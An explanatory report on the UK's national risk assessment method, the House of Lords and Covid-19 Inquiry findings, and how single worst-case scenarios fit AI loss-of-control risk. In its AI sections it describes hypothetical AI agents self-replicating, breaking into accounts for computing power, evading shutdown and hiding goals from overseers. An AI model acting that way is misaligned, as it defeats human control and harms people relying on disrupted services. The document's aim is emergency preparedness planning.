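# UK national risk assessment after the House of Lords and Covid-19 inquiries, and its fit for novel AI risks

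## How the UK assesses national risks, and the two inquiries that examined the method

The National Security Risk Assessment (NSRA) is the UK government's classified assessment of the most serious risks to the country and its overseas interests. Ministers, officials and local emergency planners use it to decide which emergencies to plan for and how severe an emergency each plan should handle. The National Risk Register (NRR) is the public version. The Cabinet Office, which coordinates work across government, published the first register in 2008. The latest edition, the UK government's *National Risk Register 2026* (2026), was published on 14 July 2026. It is meant mainly for people who plan for emergencies in businesses, charities and public bodies, while households have a separate government website.

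The register covers acute risks, which are discrete, time-bound events that need an emergency response, such as a flood or a terrorist attack. Chronic risks are long-term challenges that gradually erode the economy, security or way of life, and the government assesses them by a different method and in a different document. So far, the government has treated artificial intelligence (AI) itself mainly as a chronic risk. In *Artificial Intelligence*, a ministerial answer to a parliamentary question about AI systems escaping human control, Jarvis (2026) noted that AI is listed as a chronic risk.

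Until 2020, the UK's method for assessing national risks was well regarded. The House of Lords' *Preparing for Extreme Risks* (2021) noted that the British approach had been "internationally commended and viewed as rigorous". Hallett's *Module 1 report* (2024) found that in 2019 it was widely believed, in the UK and abroad, that few countries were better prepared for a pandemic. Covid-19 ended that reputation, and two inquiries examined what had gone wrong. The government has since changed much of the method, which must now also assess AI risks that can develop quickly and have little or no precedent.

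### One risk, from identification to publication

River flooding is a convenient risk to follow through the process, because the government has published the outline of its scenario and its scores.

Each government department first scans its own policy area for hazards and threats. The Department for Environment, Food and Rural Affairs (Defra), for example, covers environmental risks. The departments' registers contain far more risks than the NSRA can include, so officials filter them. The UK Covid-19 Inquiry (2024) released an undated internal document describing how this filtering worked. The document still treats chronic risks as part of the NSRA, so it must predate the recent reforms.

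Under those rules, a risk had to meet the legal definition of a civil emergency or otherwise pose a serious threat to national security. It also had to be a credible possibility within the next two years. For a natural hazard or an accident, that generally meant evidence of at least a 1 in 100,000 chance of the event in the coming year. For an attack, it meant credible evidence that someone had the intent and capability to carry it out, and that the UK was vulnerable to it. The harm had to be large enough to pose a major challenge to responders. The scenario also had to represent a group of similar events. The NSRA does not need separate entries for two floods with much the same consequences, because one plan can serve for both.

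A department that wanted to add a risk took its case to a cross-government steering group. The group asked whether the scenario had consequences that no existing entry captured, or was much more likely than the entries it resembled, and what adding it would mean for contingency planning. Officials set aside proposals that fell short, as "risks under review". The UK Covid-19 Inquiry document gives five possible reasons for doing so:

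- the impact would not stretch central government;
- the chance was below 1 in 100,000;
- a more likely risk had a similar impact;
- the description was too specific to assess;
- there was not enough evidence to assess the risk.

River flooding passes such a test easily because it has long records. The lack-of-evidence rule is more likely to exclude new risks from the assessment, however much harm they might cause.

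Each risk in the assessment has a lead government department, which must assess it, plan for it and lead the response. The department's secretary of state is accountable for preparedness. Both inquiries criticised how this arrangement worked in practice. The Cabinet Office coordinates and challenges the departments' work. Since 2025 this has been the role of its COBR Directorate, named after the Cabinet Office Briefing Rooms where ministers meet in a crisis.

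The owner then writes a reasonable worst-case scenario, which is the worst plausible version of the risk after highly unlikely extremes are excluded. The owner draws on its chief scientific adviser, other departments, the intelligence agencies, industry and academics. The UK government's *A Guide to the 2026 National Risk Register* (2026) gives the scenario for river flooding as a two-week event in a large urban area that cuts off essential services such as electricity and telecommunications for several weeks. The House of Lords committee called the scenario a subjective judgement, a point chosen somewhere between the worst thing that could possibly happen and the most likely outcome, so it is not a forecast.

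The scores depend on the choice of scenario because they describe that scenario and not the hazard in general. For example, Defra estimates the chance that a river flood as bad as the scenario will happen at least once within five years, not the chance of a river flooding somewhere in Britain, which is close to certain. It can base this estimate on historical data, modelling and expert analysis.

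The UK government's *National Risk Register 2025 edition* (2025) explains that assessors look only two years ahead for malicious risks, because these change faster than non-malicious ones. They weigh an attacker's intent and capability against the target's vulnerability, then convert that judgement into a percentage using a standard scale on which British intelligence analysts match words such as "unlikely" to ranges of probability. This lets them plot malicious risks, such as cyber attacks, on the same chart as non-malicious ones, such as floods.

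To score impact, the owner estimates harm in seven dimensions: human welfare, essential services, the economy, the environment, security, international order and public behaviour (including outrage). Each dimension has several indicators, which for human welfare include deaths, injuries, illness, evacuation and the need for shelter. In the 2025 register, officials score each dimension from 0 to 5 and combine the scores into one overall figure. In the 2026 guide, the result is based on the most severe consequences across the seven dimensions. The table lists the five likelihood bands beside the impact labels and the example thresholds for deaths and cost from the 2025 edition.

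| Score | Likelihood within the time window | Impact label | Deaths | Economic cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | under 0.2% | Minor | 1–8 | millions of pounds |
| 2 | 0.2–1% | Limited | 9–40 | tens of millions |
| 3 | 1–5% | Moderate | 41–200 | hundreds of millions |
| 4 | 5–25% | Significant | 201–1,000 | billions |
| 5 | over 25% | Catastrophic | over 1,000 | tens of billions |

Each risk receives one score for likelihood and another for impact. River flooding scores 3 for likelihood, meaning a 1–5% chance in five years, and 4 for impact, meaning significant harm. The scales are logarithmic. The boundary of each likelihood band is five times the one below it. The thresholds for deaths also rise roughly fivefold, while those for cost rise tenfold. In 2021 the House of Lords committee recorded a tenfold step for both likelihood and impact, so the scales have changed since it reported. The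 top likelihood band starts at only 25% because every risk in the NSRA is fairly improbable, so a scenario with a one-in-three chance falls in the same band as one that is almost certain.

Experts from outside the owning department then challenge the draft. In the older method, expert groups reviewed the most cross-cutting risks, including groups for cyber security, the economy, essential services, human welfare and the behavioural sciences. By July 2026, according to the Cabinet Office's *The UK Government Resilience Action Plan 2026 Implementation Report* (2026), independently chaired panels of technical and scientific experts reviewed the risks. The panels, whose members come from industry, charities, academia, local bodies and government, look for gaps, uncertainty and inconsistent scoring. In the process that the Lords committee described in 2021, the Government Chief Scientific Adviser,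 the deputy national security advisers and committees of officials and ministers then signed off the result. The Cabinet Office said that the full 2022 assessment drew on 25,000 items of data.

The two scores place each risk on a matrix, with likelihood on one axis and impact on the other. River flooding is in the same cell as heatwaves, a failure of the gas supply and a nuclear miscalculation abroad. Planners use the matrix to guide where they put their effort. Under the older method, risks in the red zone were likely to need their own plans, while generic plans for common consequences, such as mass casualties or a loss of power, could cover many of the others. Each score also has a confidence rating, which reflects the quality of the evidence, the assumptions behind the score and outside events that could change it. The 2025 register shows this uncertainty as lines extending from the plotted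 point.

A risk's position on the matrix can change substantially between editions. The 2025 register placed a failure of water infrastructure in the lowest impact row, but the 2026 register places it in the highest, after further analysis found much greater effects on essential services. It now shares the cell for catastrophic impact and a 5–25% likelihood with a pandemic. *Why Horizon Scanning Matters* (2026), an article from the BCI, a professional body for business continuity, interprets these two as the most severe risks in the current register.

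The last step is publication, when the government leaves out some highly sensitive risks entirely. In the 2025 edition, it grouped other sensitive risks and plotted each group at the average of its risks' scores. The 2019 NSRA contained about 130 risks, and the 2025 register contained 89. The 2026 register contains 87 standalone risks and 8 linked scenarios, 95 entries in all. Defence Online (2026) counted seven new risks, including interference in the democratic process, cyber attacks on water infrastructure and police systems, and "digital resilience failure", which draws on the global IT outage of July 2024.

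The phrase "linked scenarios" probably refers to variants of a single risk rather than different emergencies that strike together. The matrix in the 2026 guide splits five risks into lettered variants, such as tidal, river and surface water flooding (53a, 53b and 53c), which adds exactly eight entries to the count. In the 2025 register, such letters mark different scenarios of one risk. Risk owners are supposed to note combinations of different risks separately, beside the score, and Jarvis (2026), in *National Security*, told Parliament that policymakers are encouraged to identify them at every update.

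The national entry for river flooding is a starting point for local assessments. England has 38 local resilience forums, which are partnerships of emergency services, councils, health bodies and other public agencies. They use the NSRA to write community risk registers for their own areas, and flooding is a high priority in all of them.

### The two inquiries

The House of Lords appointed its Select Committee on Risk Assessment and Risk Planning on 15 October 2020. Lord Arbuthnot, a former chair of the Commons defence committee, led its twelve members, who included two former defence secretaries, the astronomer Lord Rees and the engineer Lord Mair. Their remit was "to consider risk assessment and risk planning in the context of disruptive national hazards". They chose to examine risks of every kind rather than run a Covid-19 inquiry. They asked, among other questions, whether the system could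 adapt to extreme, unpredicted or unknown scenarios.

Between November 2020 and June 2021 the committee heard 85 witnesses in 29 oral sessions and received 99 written submissions. Its case studies covered biosecurity, infrastructure, the nuclear, oil and gas industries, and AI. It questioned the head of the Cabinet Office unit that ran the NSRA, and former and serving government chief scientific advisers. The government let members read the Official-Sensitive version of the NSRA, though a more highly classified version, marked Secret, also existed. Members could not discuss the contents in public, but they checked their conclusions against them. Few outside critics of the method have had that access. The committee published its report on 3 December 2021.

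The UK Covid-19 Inquiry, by contrast, is a statutory inquiry, so it can compel people to hand over documents and testify under oath. Boris Johnson, then prime minister, announced it in May 2021, and Baroness Hallett, a retired Court of Appeal judge, became its chair that December. More than 20,000 people and organisations responded to a consultation on its terms of reference. Hallett split the work into modules, the first of which examined the UK's resilience and preparedness before the pandemic. For that module, her team obtained more than 200 witness statements, disclosed over 18,000 documents to the parties, and called 68 witnesses at hearings in June and July 2023. The inquiry published its report on the module on 18 July 2024.

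Hallett had the power to obtain records that a parliamentary committee might never see, and she could follow the preparations for one emergency over many years. But she was extrapolating from that single, very large case when she made recommendations for other kinds of crisis. The Lords committee had less evidence on any given risk but covered a much wider range, and it took evidence on AI, which Hallett did not. The two inquiries found much the same faults despite working from such different evidence, which is a good reason to take those findings seriously.

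### What they found

The House of Lords committee judged the NSRA "not rigorous enough to justify the confidence placed in it". It said the assessment was biased against low-likelihood, high-impact events and did not account for chronic risks or for interconnected or cascading risks, in which a failure in one system sets off failures in others. It also warned that giving every risk a likelihood and an impact score might mislead ministers about which risks to prioritise and give them a false sense of confidence.

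The committee also criticised how the government used the assessment. It found that officials defaulted to secrecy, so local responders, volunteers and businesses struggled to get the information they needed to prepare. It also found that listing risks did little to prompt preparation, and that nobody independently audited departments' plans. The government was then setting up an office to scan for emerging technologies, but the committee noted that the government had no plans to feed the results into the NSRA.

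The committee wanted a more dynamic, data-driven assessment linked directly to preparation, mitigation and response. It also wanted the government to put less effort into forecasting separate risks and more into general resilience, meaning the ability to withstand and recover from unforeseen shocks.

Hallett was, if anything, blunter, writing of "fatal strategic flaws" in the assessment of risk and concluding that the UK had prepared for the wrong pandemic. She made five criticisms of risk assessment. Officials had relied too much on a single scenario, an influenza pandemic. They had planned to deal with the effects of a disease more than to stop its spread. They had given too little thought to how risks connect and make one another worse. They had neglected long-term risks and their effects on vulnerable people. And they had not tied the assessment closely enough to a strategy, or to the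 skills, technology, infrastructure and resources that a strategy would need.

Her report made ten recommendations, and the third deals with the method itself. Recommendation 3 asks the UK government and the devolved administrations of Scotland, Wales and Northern Ireland to work together on a new approach that no longer relies on single reasonable worst-case scenarios. The new approach should:

1. assess a wider range of scenarios, representative of the different risks and of the range within each kind of risk;
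2. consider how to prevent and mitigate an emergency, as well as how to deal with its consequences;
3. analyse fully how the combined impacts of different risks may complicate or worsen an emergency;
4. assess long-term risks alongside short-term ones, and consider how they interact;
5. assess the impact of each risk on vulnerable people;
6. take account of the UK's capacity and capabilities;
7. reflect the particular circumstances of England, Scotland, Wales and Northern Ireland, as well as those of the UK as a whole.

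The list is a demanding standard for any risk, and most of it applies to AI with little change. But it leaves out three of the Lords committee's concerns: how far ahead an assessment should look, how quickly a risk can develop once it starts, and how much of the assessment should be visible to people outside government.

### Responses and reforms, 2022–2026

- March 2022: the government replied to the Lords committee.
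- Autumn 2022: officials completed a full NSRA, the basis for the next public register.
- December 2022: the government published its Resilience Framework, a plan for strengthening the whole system of emergency preparation.
- March 2023: in a review of foreign and security policy, the government announced a separate process for chronic risks.
- August 2023: a new edition of the register appeared. In its foreword the UK government acknowledged a need to be "more open than ever" about risk.
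- July 2024: a newly elected government set up the National Security Council (Resilience), a committee of ministers. After Hallett's report it also began a review of national resilience. The UK government has since marked her first recommendation, for a single ministerial committee on whole-system emergencies, as closed.
- 16 January 2025: the government responded to the Module 1 report. On the same day it published the UK government's *National Risk Register 2025* (2025), the first edition to draw on a "dynamic" NSRA, in which officials reassess risks on a more regular basis.
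- 8 July 2025: the UK government's *Chronic risks analysis* (2025) set out 26 medium- to long-term risks under seven themes. The Resilience Action Plan, the government's current strategy for resilience, came out the same month.
- During 2025: the Cabinet Office merged its unit for long-term resilience with its crisis response unit to form the COBR Directorate.
- March 2026: the government answered the Covid Inquiry's Module 2 report, on political decision-making in the pandemic, with further changes to crisis response.
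- 11 June 2026: the UK Health Security Agency, the public health body that deals with infectious disease and other external threats to health, published UKHSA's *Health Security Risk Assessment (HSRA) 2025 edition* (2026), which applies NSRA techniques to health emergencies.
- 14 July 2026: the government published the 2026 register, the guide to it and a progress report on the Resilience Action Plan. The Cabinet Office reported there that it had held the largest national pandemic exercise in the country's history. It had also opened a call for views on the Civil Contingencies Act 2004, the law that sets out who must prepare for emergencies.

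## Planning around a single worst-case scenario

Each department scores its reasonable worst-case scenario and plans for it, so a poor choice of scenario affects all the later work.

### How officials build the scenario

The House of Lords committee published a diagram of the process, based on private correspondence with the Cabinet Office. It shows independent expert groups reviewing the scenario before the department fills in the template for the rest of the assessment. The department has already chosen the event when the Government Chief Scientific Adviser sees the estimates. By then it is probably easier to question a figure than to ask for a different event.

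Hallett (2024) noted in her Module 1 report, *The resilience and preparedness of the United Kingdom*, that officials deliberately used one scenario to represent each group of similar risks instead of trying to describe every possible emergency. This saves much work, but it fails if a group contains an emergency that needs a different response from the one the scenario calls for.

Planners have good reason to want a single scenario, because hospitals, councils and power companies that must work together in an emergency need the same assumptions about how many people will fall ill and how long services will be down. Without a national scenario, each of England's 38 local resilience forums would have to make its own guess. The UK's 2011 strategy for pandemic influenza assumed that half the population would fall ill and that 1–4% of them would need hospital care. In a population of 67 million,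 that means between 335,000 and 1.34 million patients, and each hospital can work out its share.

The reasonable worst-case scenario also helps ministers decide how much preparation is enough. It is more severe than the most likely version of a risk, because a plan for that version would fail in a bad year, but less severe than the worst imaginable version, because preparing for that could take any amount of money.

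The main danger is that people treat the scenario as a forecast, although the government's own guidance warned against this. In her 2010 review of the response to the 2009–10 swine flu pandemic, Dame Deirdre Hine recorded unease that people could mistake a reasonable worst case for a prediction, when it was only one scenario to plan against. Hallett agreed, and argued that using several scenarios, up to and beyond the reasonable worst case, would produce more sophisticated plans and a greater range of possible responses.

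### The pandemic scenarios of 2014, 2016 and 2019

Before Covid-19, the UK's risk assessments contained only two scenarios for infectious disease in humans: an influenza pandemic and an "emerging infectious disease" (a new or newly spreading infection other than influenza). Officials assumed that the second would cause a much smaller outbreak. Hallett set out the assumptions used in three successive assessments.

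| Assessment | Influenza pandemic: people ill | Influenza pandemic: deaths | Emerging disease: people ill | Emerging disease: deaths |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2014 | half the population | 750,000 | 2,000 | 200 |
| 2016 | half the population (30 million) | 750,000 | 2,000–10,000 | 101–1,000 |
| 2019 | half the population (32.8 million) | 820,000 | 2,000 | 200 |

In 2019, officials assumed that 32.8 million people would fall ill with influenza and that 2.5% of them would die, which gives 820,000 deaths.

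The government's 2017 public register projected "100 fatalities" from an emerging disease, a figure the House of Lords committee contrasted with the death toll from Covid-19. This figure is better known than those in the classified assessments, but it is lower than all of them and, on its own, gives a misleading impression of what the government expected. The government had planned for a pandemic that would kill hundreds of thousands, but it had assumed that only influenza could do this and that any other new disease would cause only a small outbreak.

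This assumption had a weak basis. In February 2013 the Advisory Committee on Dangerous Pathogens, an expert committee of the Department of Health, advised that an emerging infectious disease was "likely" and "probable", but that nobody could yet say more about its likelihood or impact. The department still needed numbers for the scenario, so it took them from the 2002–03 outbreak of severe acute respiratory syndrome (SARS), a coronavirus disease that spread to several countries before health authorities contained it. Hallett called it a significant error to use SARS as the sole basis for the scenario, because it led planners to believe that a new disease other than influenza would not spread easily enough to cause a pandemic.

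The two columns of deaths also rest on different assumptions about the response. The influenza scenario left out all countermeasures because their effect would depend on the virus and was hard to predict. The 2019 scenario for an emerging disease assumed that basic contact tracing would bring the outbreak under control, and Hallett inferred that the earlier versions had done the same. The emerging disease figure was therefore low partly because officials expected the response to succeed. No scenario covered a new disease that became a pandemic and needed far more contact tracing than a small outbreak would.

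The assessments also gave false reassurance about planning. Between 2008 and 2019 they repeatedly stated that the health department had a national contingency plan for SARS. Hallett asked for it, but the government disclosed no UK-wide plan for SARS or any similar disease, and she was not satisfied that one had ever existed. She received only interim plans from two public health agencies: a 2003 plan for SARS and a 2014 plan for Middle East respiratory syndrome (MERS), another coronavirus disease.

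### From a death toll to a plan for coping with it

When Covid-19 arrived, the UK's only nationwide pandemic strategy was the 2011 influenza strategy. It assumed that the authorities would almost certainly be unable to contain a new virus, either in the country where it emerged or on arrival in the UK. It also assumed that local measures to slow the spread would have little effect nationally and could not be relied on to delay the virus. On those assumptions, the government's remaining task was to deal with the illness and death that the virus caused.

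Under the strategy, planners therefore had to be able to "cope with" 210,000 to 315,000 additional deaths in as little as 15 weeks, perhaps half of them in the worst three weeks. The government would encourage healthy people to carry on with their normal lives for as long as possible, while taking basic precautions. It would rely on people to follow advice voluntarily, and would use legal powers only as a last resort. Hallett pointed out that the UK's reputation before 2020 for being well prepared meant that it was thought able to manage this many deaths, and too little of the strategy was about preventing them.

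The two main alternatives were mitigation and suppression. Mitigation uses limited measures to delay and flatten the peak of an epidemic, which spreads the pressure on hospitals over time even if a similar number of people eventually catch the disease. Suppression uses much stronger measures to reverse the spread, so that most people avoid infection, at least for a time. The 2011 strategy described the effectiveness of mitigation as "not certain" and did not mention suppression. As a result, officials had not properly considered the costs and side effects of either approach before January 2020, and the UK then used both.

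Witnesses disagreed about how far the scenario itself was to blame. John Edmunds, a professor of infectious disease modelling, attributed the failure to the influenza scenario being largely unmitigated. Matt Hancock, who was health secretary when the pandemic began, blamed a "flawed doctrine" of dealing with a disaster instead of preventing one, and considered this a much bigger error than preparing for the wrong virus. He had been responsible for the strategy since July 2018, so he had an interest in blaming a doctrine he had inherited, but his predecessor, Jeremy Hunt, agreed. Sir Christopher Whitty, England's chief medical officer, partly agreed. He thought planners had given too little thought to stopping a pandemic, but also needed a practical plan for what to do if everything else failed.

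The scenario was only partly to blame. According to Hancock, reliance on voluntary advice was a deliberate policy that the government had reaffirmed in 2017. Under the 2011 strategy, planners were also supposed to prepare for a wide range of scenarios, not just the reasonable worst case. An unmitigated scenario is useful because it shows what a disease could do if nobody acted. The mistake was having no second scenario to show how much of the harm the government could prevent and what that would require. Sir Mark Walport, then Government Chief Scientific Adviser, had raised the general problem with the prime minister in October 2013. He wrote that departments used the assessment fairly well to plan how they would handle an emergency and clear up afterwards, but varied in how well they used it to decide on prevention. He raised the problem with officials twice in 2014, and told the inquiry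 that he had begun to sound like "a broken record".

Because officials planned for the two disease scenarios separately, they also did not share useful methods between them. In NHS England's programme for dangerous infections such as SARS, staff routinely tested patients, traced their contacts and isolated those who might spread the disease. Hallett concluded that the government could have prepared to do the same nationally if officials had considered the two kinds of disease together. Instead, the health department relied on the idea that a country "ready for flu" would be "ready for anything". The government largely abandoned the influenza strategy when Covid-19 struck.

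### Whether anyone could have foreseen the right scenario

Several departments and witnesses told the inquiry that Covid-19 was a "black swan", a catastrophe so far outside experience that nobody could reasonably have expected it. If they were right, the scenario was missing because of bad luck rather than a fault in the method.

Hallett rejected this argument because the recent SARS and MERS outbreaks had shown that another coronavirus outbreak, even a pandemic, was foreseeable. She called the lack of such a scenario a "fundamental error" by the health department and the Civil Contingencies Secretariat, the Cabinet Office unit that then ran the assessment.

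The right scenario is easy to choose afterwards, but Hallett's criticism requires only that officials should have considered that a new pathogen of some kind might spread as widely as influenza. They did not need to predict the virus itself. Experts throughout the Western world had advised that influenza was the greatest large-scale threat to health, and she accepted that it still is. She also thought it rational to have one scenario for an influenza pandemic and one for a smaller outbreak of another disease. Expert witnesses on risk told her that most civil emergencies are foreseeable in some form, though Sir Oliver Letwin, a former minister for government policy, cautioned that foreknowledge is never complete and that surprises will occur however much a government plans.

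### What the government changed and what it kept

The national risk assessment now handles disease better. Hallett found that the 2022 NSRA had more generic scenarios for pandemics and emerging diseases, which she welcomed as a work in progress. Health planning now covers five routes of transmission, including the respiratory route. Whitty and other scientists had told the inquiry that preparations should consider every route by which an infection can spread. Officials have also introduced a scenario for "disease X", a placeholder for a serious disease caused by a pathogen not yet identified.

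Disease X is the more interesting change in method. Planners can no longer copy figures from one past outbreak of a named disease, as the health department did with SARS. They have to decide how the disease spreads, how quickly, and how severe it is, and they can change any of these without waiting for a new pathogen to appear. They can still use the long record of epidemics to judge which values are plausible.

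The register and guide of July 2026 still give each risk one reasonable worst-case scenario, except for five risks that officials split into lettered variants, each with its own single scenario. This falls well short of Hallett's Recommendation 3, which asked for scenarios that cover the range within each kind of risk. The Royal Academy of Engineering had already recommended a range of scenarios for every risk when it reviewed the NSRA for the Cabinet Office in 2021.

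Officials gave the inquiry practical reasons for having so few scenarios. Katharine Hammond, who ran the Civil Contingencies Secretariat from 2016 to 2020, said it was not reasonable to plan for everything that could happen. The system was meant to identify the response capability the country needed through good risk assessment, then adapt it quickly to the emergency that arrived. She also said that several pandemic scenarios would have taken too many resources, and that her unit "did not realistically have the capacity" to produce them. Sir Christopher Wormald, the most senior official in the health department, thought instead that the department had relied too much on plans of any kind. He said it now aimed to build flexible response capabilities that it could combine to suit the disease.

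The argument about resources has some merit, because three scenarios for each of the 95 entries in the 2026 register would mean 285 to write, review and update. Most risks do not need three, however. A larger river flood needs more boats, pumps and shelters than a smaller one, but much the same plan works for both. Extra scenarios are worth the work when a different scenario calls for a different plan, as it did with pandemics.

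Planners still need scenarios when they build flexible response capability, because what they buy and whom they train depend on ideas about what might happen. The influenza strategy was supposed to be flexible, but it was based on a single idea of what a pandemic would be like.

### Writing one scenario for loss of control

Loss of control is a situation in which AI systems act outside human direction and people cannot readily stop or correct them. Because the government lists AI as a chronic risk, it has not had to publish a reasonable worst-case scenario for such an event. Using the river flooding scenario as a model, a department might write something like this:

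*An AI agent that manages computing services for a large company copies itself to servers elsewhere. Over two weeks it breaks into other organisations' accounts to obtain more computing power, and the intrusions interrupt payments and hospital bookings in several UK cities. The company and its cloud providers then find the copies and shut them down. Services recover within a month.*

This scenario gives a duration, a location and a list of affected services, but its author also made at least four unstated choices, each of which changes the plan.

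One is the actor. In the draft, a known company runs the system, so the government's first step is to contact that company and make sure it acts. The system could instead be an open-weight model, which anyone can download and run, and which its developer can't withdraw once people have copies. The response would then depend on cloud providers, network defenders and foreign governments. The Government Office for Science's *AI Scenarios 2030* (2026), which describes five possible futures for policymakers, includes one of this kind, called Open Frontier. In it, operators lose control of AI systems because the systems pursue unintended goals, because someone sabotages them or because failures spread from one agent to another. Sabotage would also make the event a malicious risk under the NSRA's rules, so assessors would look two years ahead instead of five, even if the damage were identical.

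The draft also assumes that the event takes two weeks, which gives officials time to meet, take legal advice and negotiate with companies. None of this would be possible if the copies spread in a few hours. Somebody would need authority, agreed in advance, to disconnect systems immediately, and staff able to do it at any time of day. If the system gained influence over several years, the work would fall mainly to regulators and investigators, and there might never be a clear moment to declare an emergency.

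The draft also assumes that the companies manage to shut down every copy, much as the 2019 scenario for an emerging disease assumed that contact tracing would stop the outbreak. Planners who relied on it would never test what happens if the shutdown fails. Even a successful shutdown could cause an emergency if hospitals and banks had come to depend on the system. Planners would then need manual procedures and enough people who still knew how to use them.

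Finally, the intrusions in the draft cause visible failures, which provide plenty of warning. In Take-Off, another of the Government Office for Science futures, the leading AI system hides its goals. Incidents seem isolated, attempted fixes appear to work, and the strongest public sign of trouble is a leaked memo. An emergency plan that begins when services fail would start far too late. The government would need ways to detect the problem earlier, and rules for acting on evidence that experts still disputed.

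Asking which version is reasonable does little to help a department settle these choices. A reasonable scenario leaves out highly unlikely extremes. For floods, long records help to show which extremes those are. There is no comparable record for loss of control of AI. AI agents have acted outside their instructions in real incidents, but none of these incidents has come close to a national emergency.

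The author could use the largest incident so far, as the health department did with SARS, but would probably end up with a small event that technicians contain. Experts asked for an estimate might reply, as the Advisory Committee on Dangerous Pathogens did in 2013, that nobody can yet suggest one. A department that then kept strictly to the rule would exclude something like Take-Off because no evidence showed it to be likely enough. It would be treating a lack of evidence as a low probability, since it would have no good evidence that the event was too unlikely either.

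### The five AI 2030 scenarios

The Government Office for Science, led by the Government Chief Scientific Adviser, took a different approach by publishing five scenarios on 15 June 2026. It worked on them with the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology and the AI Security Institute (AISI), the government body that tests advanced AI models. The scenarios update a set that the Office first developed in 2023.

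In 2023, the office began with five important and highly uncertain questions about AI. For each question it chose two extreme but plausible answers for 2030, which gave 32 possible combinations. It removed the inconsistent combinations, which left 13, and experts voted for the five they considered most diverse and informative. More than 70 experts contributed to that first set. For the 2026 edition, the office rewrote the evidence and all the scenarios, and introduced one with entirely new themes, Augmented Growth, to give a more balanced picture of risks and opportunities. It also separated AI's effect on jobs from how widely people use AI, which brought the number of uncertainties to six. The office scored each scenario from 1 to 5 on all six.

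| Scenario | AI capability | Access to leading AI | Security | Adoption | Job displacement | Global cooperation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slow Burn | 1 | 3 | 4 | 1 | 1 | 3 |
| Open Frontier | 1 | 5 | 2 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Augmented Growth | 3 | 3 | 5 | 4 | 2 | 5 |
| Transformation Economy | 3 | 1 | 4 | 5 | 4 | 1 |
| Take-Off | 5 | 2 | 1 | 4 | 5 | 1 |

A high score for security means that AI systems mostly act as intended and that malicious use is less frequent and severe. The scores are relative to what the office considers plausible by 2030, so even a 1 for AI capability describes systems substantially more capable than those of 2026.

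In Slow Burn, AI progress slows after 2028 because of limits on computing power, data and model design. Organisations give AI little autonomy, and cyber defences generally keep up with attackers. In Open Frontier, AI is equally capable, but open-weight models have nearly caught up with the best commercial ones, and attackers generally have the advantage. Rogue AI systems cause service outages, gather resources and evade attempts to shut them down.

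In the next two scenarios, AI keeps improving until it can do most of a remote worker's job. In Augmented Growth, earlier accidents have led allied countries to agree safety standards. People still supervise most tasks, and the economy booms. In Transformation Economy, two US companies supply most of the leading systems. The technology is generally safe, but it replaces so many workers that UK unemployment reaches levels typical of a recession.

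Take-Off assumes that AI speeds up its own development. From 2029 the leading systems outperform human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks, while an arms race between the United States and China takes priority over safety. The most advanced system acquired hidden goals during training and controls critical systems.

In the five scenarios, people lose control of AI systems in the future with the highest AI capability and also in Open Frontier, one of those with the lowest. Control mostly holds in the two futures with capability levels in between. A single scenario could not show this pattern. A department that waited for a dramatic advance in AI before preparing for loss of control would be unprepared for Open Frontier. Using five scenarios also avoids letting one case stand for a whole group, the mistake that caused so much trouble with influenza.

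But the set cannot replace a reasonable worst-case scenario, because the office designed it for testing policies. The office also wanted the five futures to contrast with one another and to balance risks with opportunities, and none is meant to mark the level of harm that responders should be able to handle. The set gives no likelihoods, which the office considers outside its scope. The office argues that collecting more data or calculating probabilities cannot resolve uncertainty this deep. That is defensible, but it leaves planners with no basis for choosing between the futures or deciding how much to spend on each.

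The Government Office for Science's scenarios also leave out any action by the UK government, so that departments can test different policies against them. The influenza scenario left out countermeasures too, and planners came to treat its death toll as inevitable. The office has guarded against this better, by stating the assumption openly and asking users what action would change the outcome.

The biggest gap for responders is that the scenarios describe the world in 2030 rather than a particular emergency. The river flooding scenario specifies how long the event lasts and which services fail. Open Frontier includes service outages caused by rogue systems, but a hospital could not use it to estimate how many days it might have to manage without its booking system. The single security score also combines malicious use with loss of control, although these may need different responses.

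The office leaves this more detailed work to departments and encourages them to write versions for their own areas. The Department of Health and Social Care has already done so, taking high AI capability as given and selecting Augmented Growth, Transformation Economy and Take-Off. It extended these scenarios further into the future and tested them in interviews with clinicians, regulators and others. The selection was sensible for testing long-term strategy for health and care. It would leave a serious gap in emergency planning, because it omits Open Frontier, in which rogue systems cause outages without any great advance in AI.

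To prepare for loss of control, a department would need to turn these futures into a few specific events. It could take the draft about the runaway agent and write one version in which the company can shut the system down and another in which nobody can, then vary the speed and the amount of warning. It could then compare its plans for each version to find preparations that are useful in most of them. For example, hospitals that can take bookings without the affected system are better off in every version, but a legal power to order a company to switch off its model helps only if the company still controls it.

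## Scoring likelihood and impact

After choosing a scenario, a department scores it for likelihood and impact, and its place on the matrix depends entirely on those two numbers.

### How officials arrive at the numbers

Long records can make the likelihood of a natural hazard simple to calculate. If they suggest that a river reaches a certain height once in 100 years on average, the chance of such a flood is 1% in any one year and about 4.9% over five years. The five-year figure is just below the 5% boundary with the next band, so the flood scores 3 for likelihood.

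Past attacks are a less useful guide because attackers change their targets and methods, so assessors depend on the scale of probability words that intelligence analysts use. The UK government's *National Risk Register* (2023) shows this scale beside the five likelihood bands, but the two match poorly. "Remote chance" means 0–5%, which covers the three lowest bands, so assessors need a more precise estimate to tell a 0.1% chance from a 4% chance. "Unlikely" means 25–35%, so an attack that analysts consider unlikely receives the highest likelihood score.

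Sir Patrick Vallance, then Government Chief Scientific Adviser, told the House of Lords committee that using different methods for hazards and attacks could produce "a potentially skewed planning and funding system".

For impact, officials consider the scope, scale and duration of the harm in each of the seven dimensions. The 2025 register's thresholds for deaths and cost imply a rough exchange rate between lives and money. At the top of level 1, eight deaths count the same as a loss of just under £10 million, or about £1.2 million per death. At the top of level 4, the equivalent figures are 1,000 deaths and just under £10 billion, or about £10 million per death. Financial losses therefore carry less weight against deaths as emergencies get larger, though the government does not present the scale as a price on life.

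Officials also need a rule for combining the seven dimensions. Sir John Beddington, a former Government Chief Scientific Adviser, told the Lords committee that the average then in use was not meaningful. A failure that scored 5 for essential services and 1 for each of the other six dimensions would average only 1.6. In the UK government's 2026 guide, the most severe consequences mainly determine the score, so the same failure would probably score close to 5. This matters for AI because a failure of widely used AI systems could halt essential services without killing many people directly.

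### False confidence

The Lords committee's main objection was that nobody can accurately quantify the likelihood of many risks. It noted that estimates can be uncertain by at least a factor of ten, especially for attacks. The matrix shows each risk at a single position, but each likelihood band is only about five times as high as the one below it, so a tenfold range in the middle of the scale always covers at least two bands and sometimes three.

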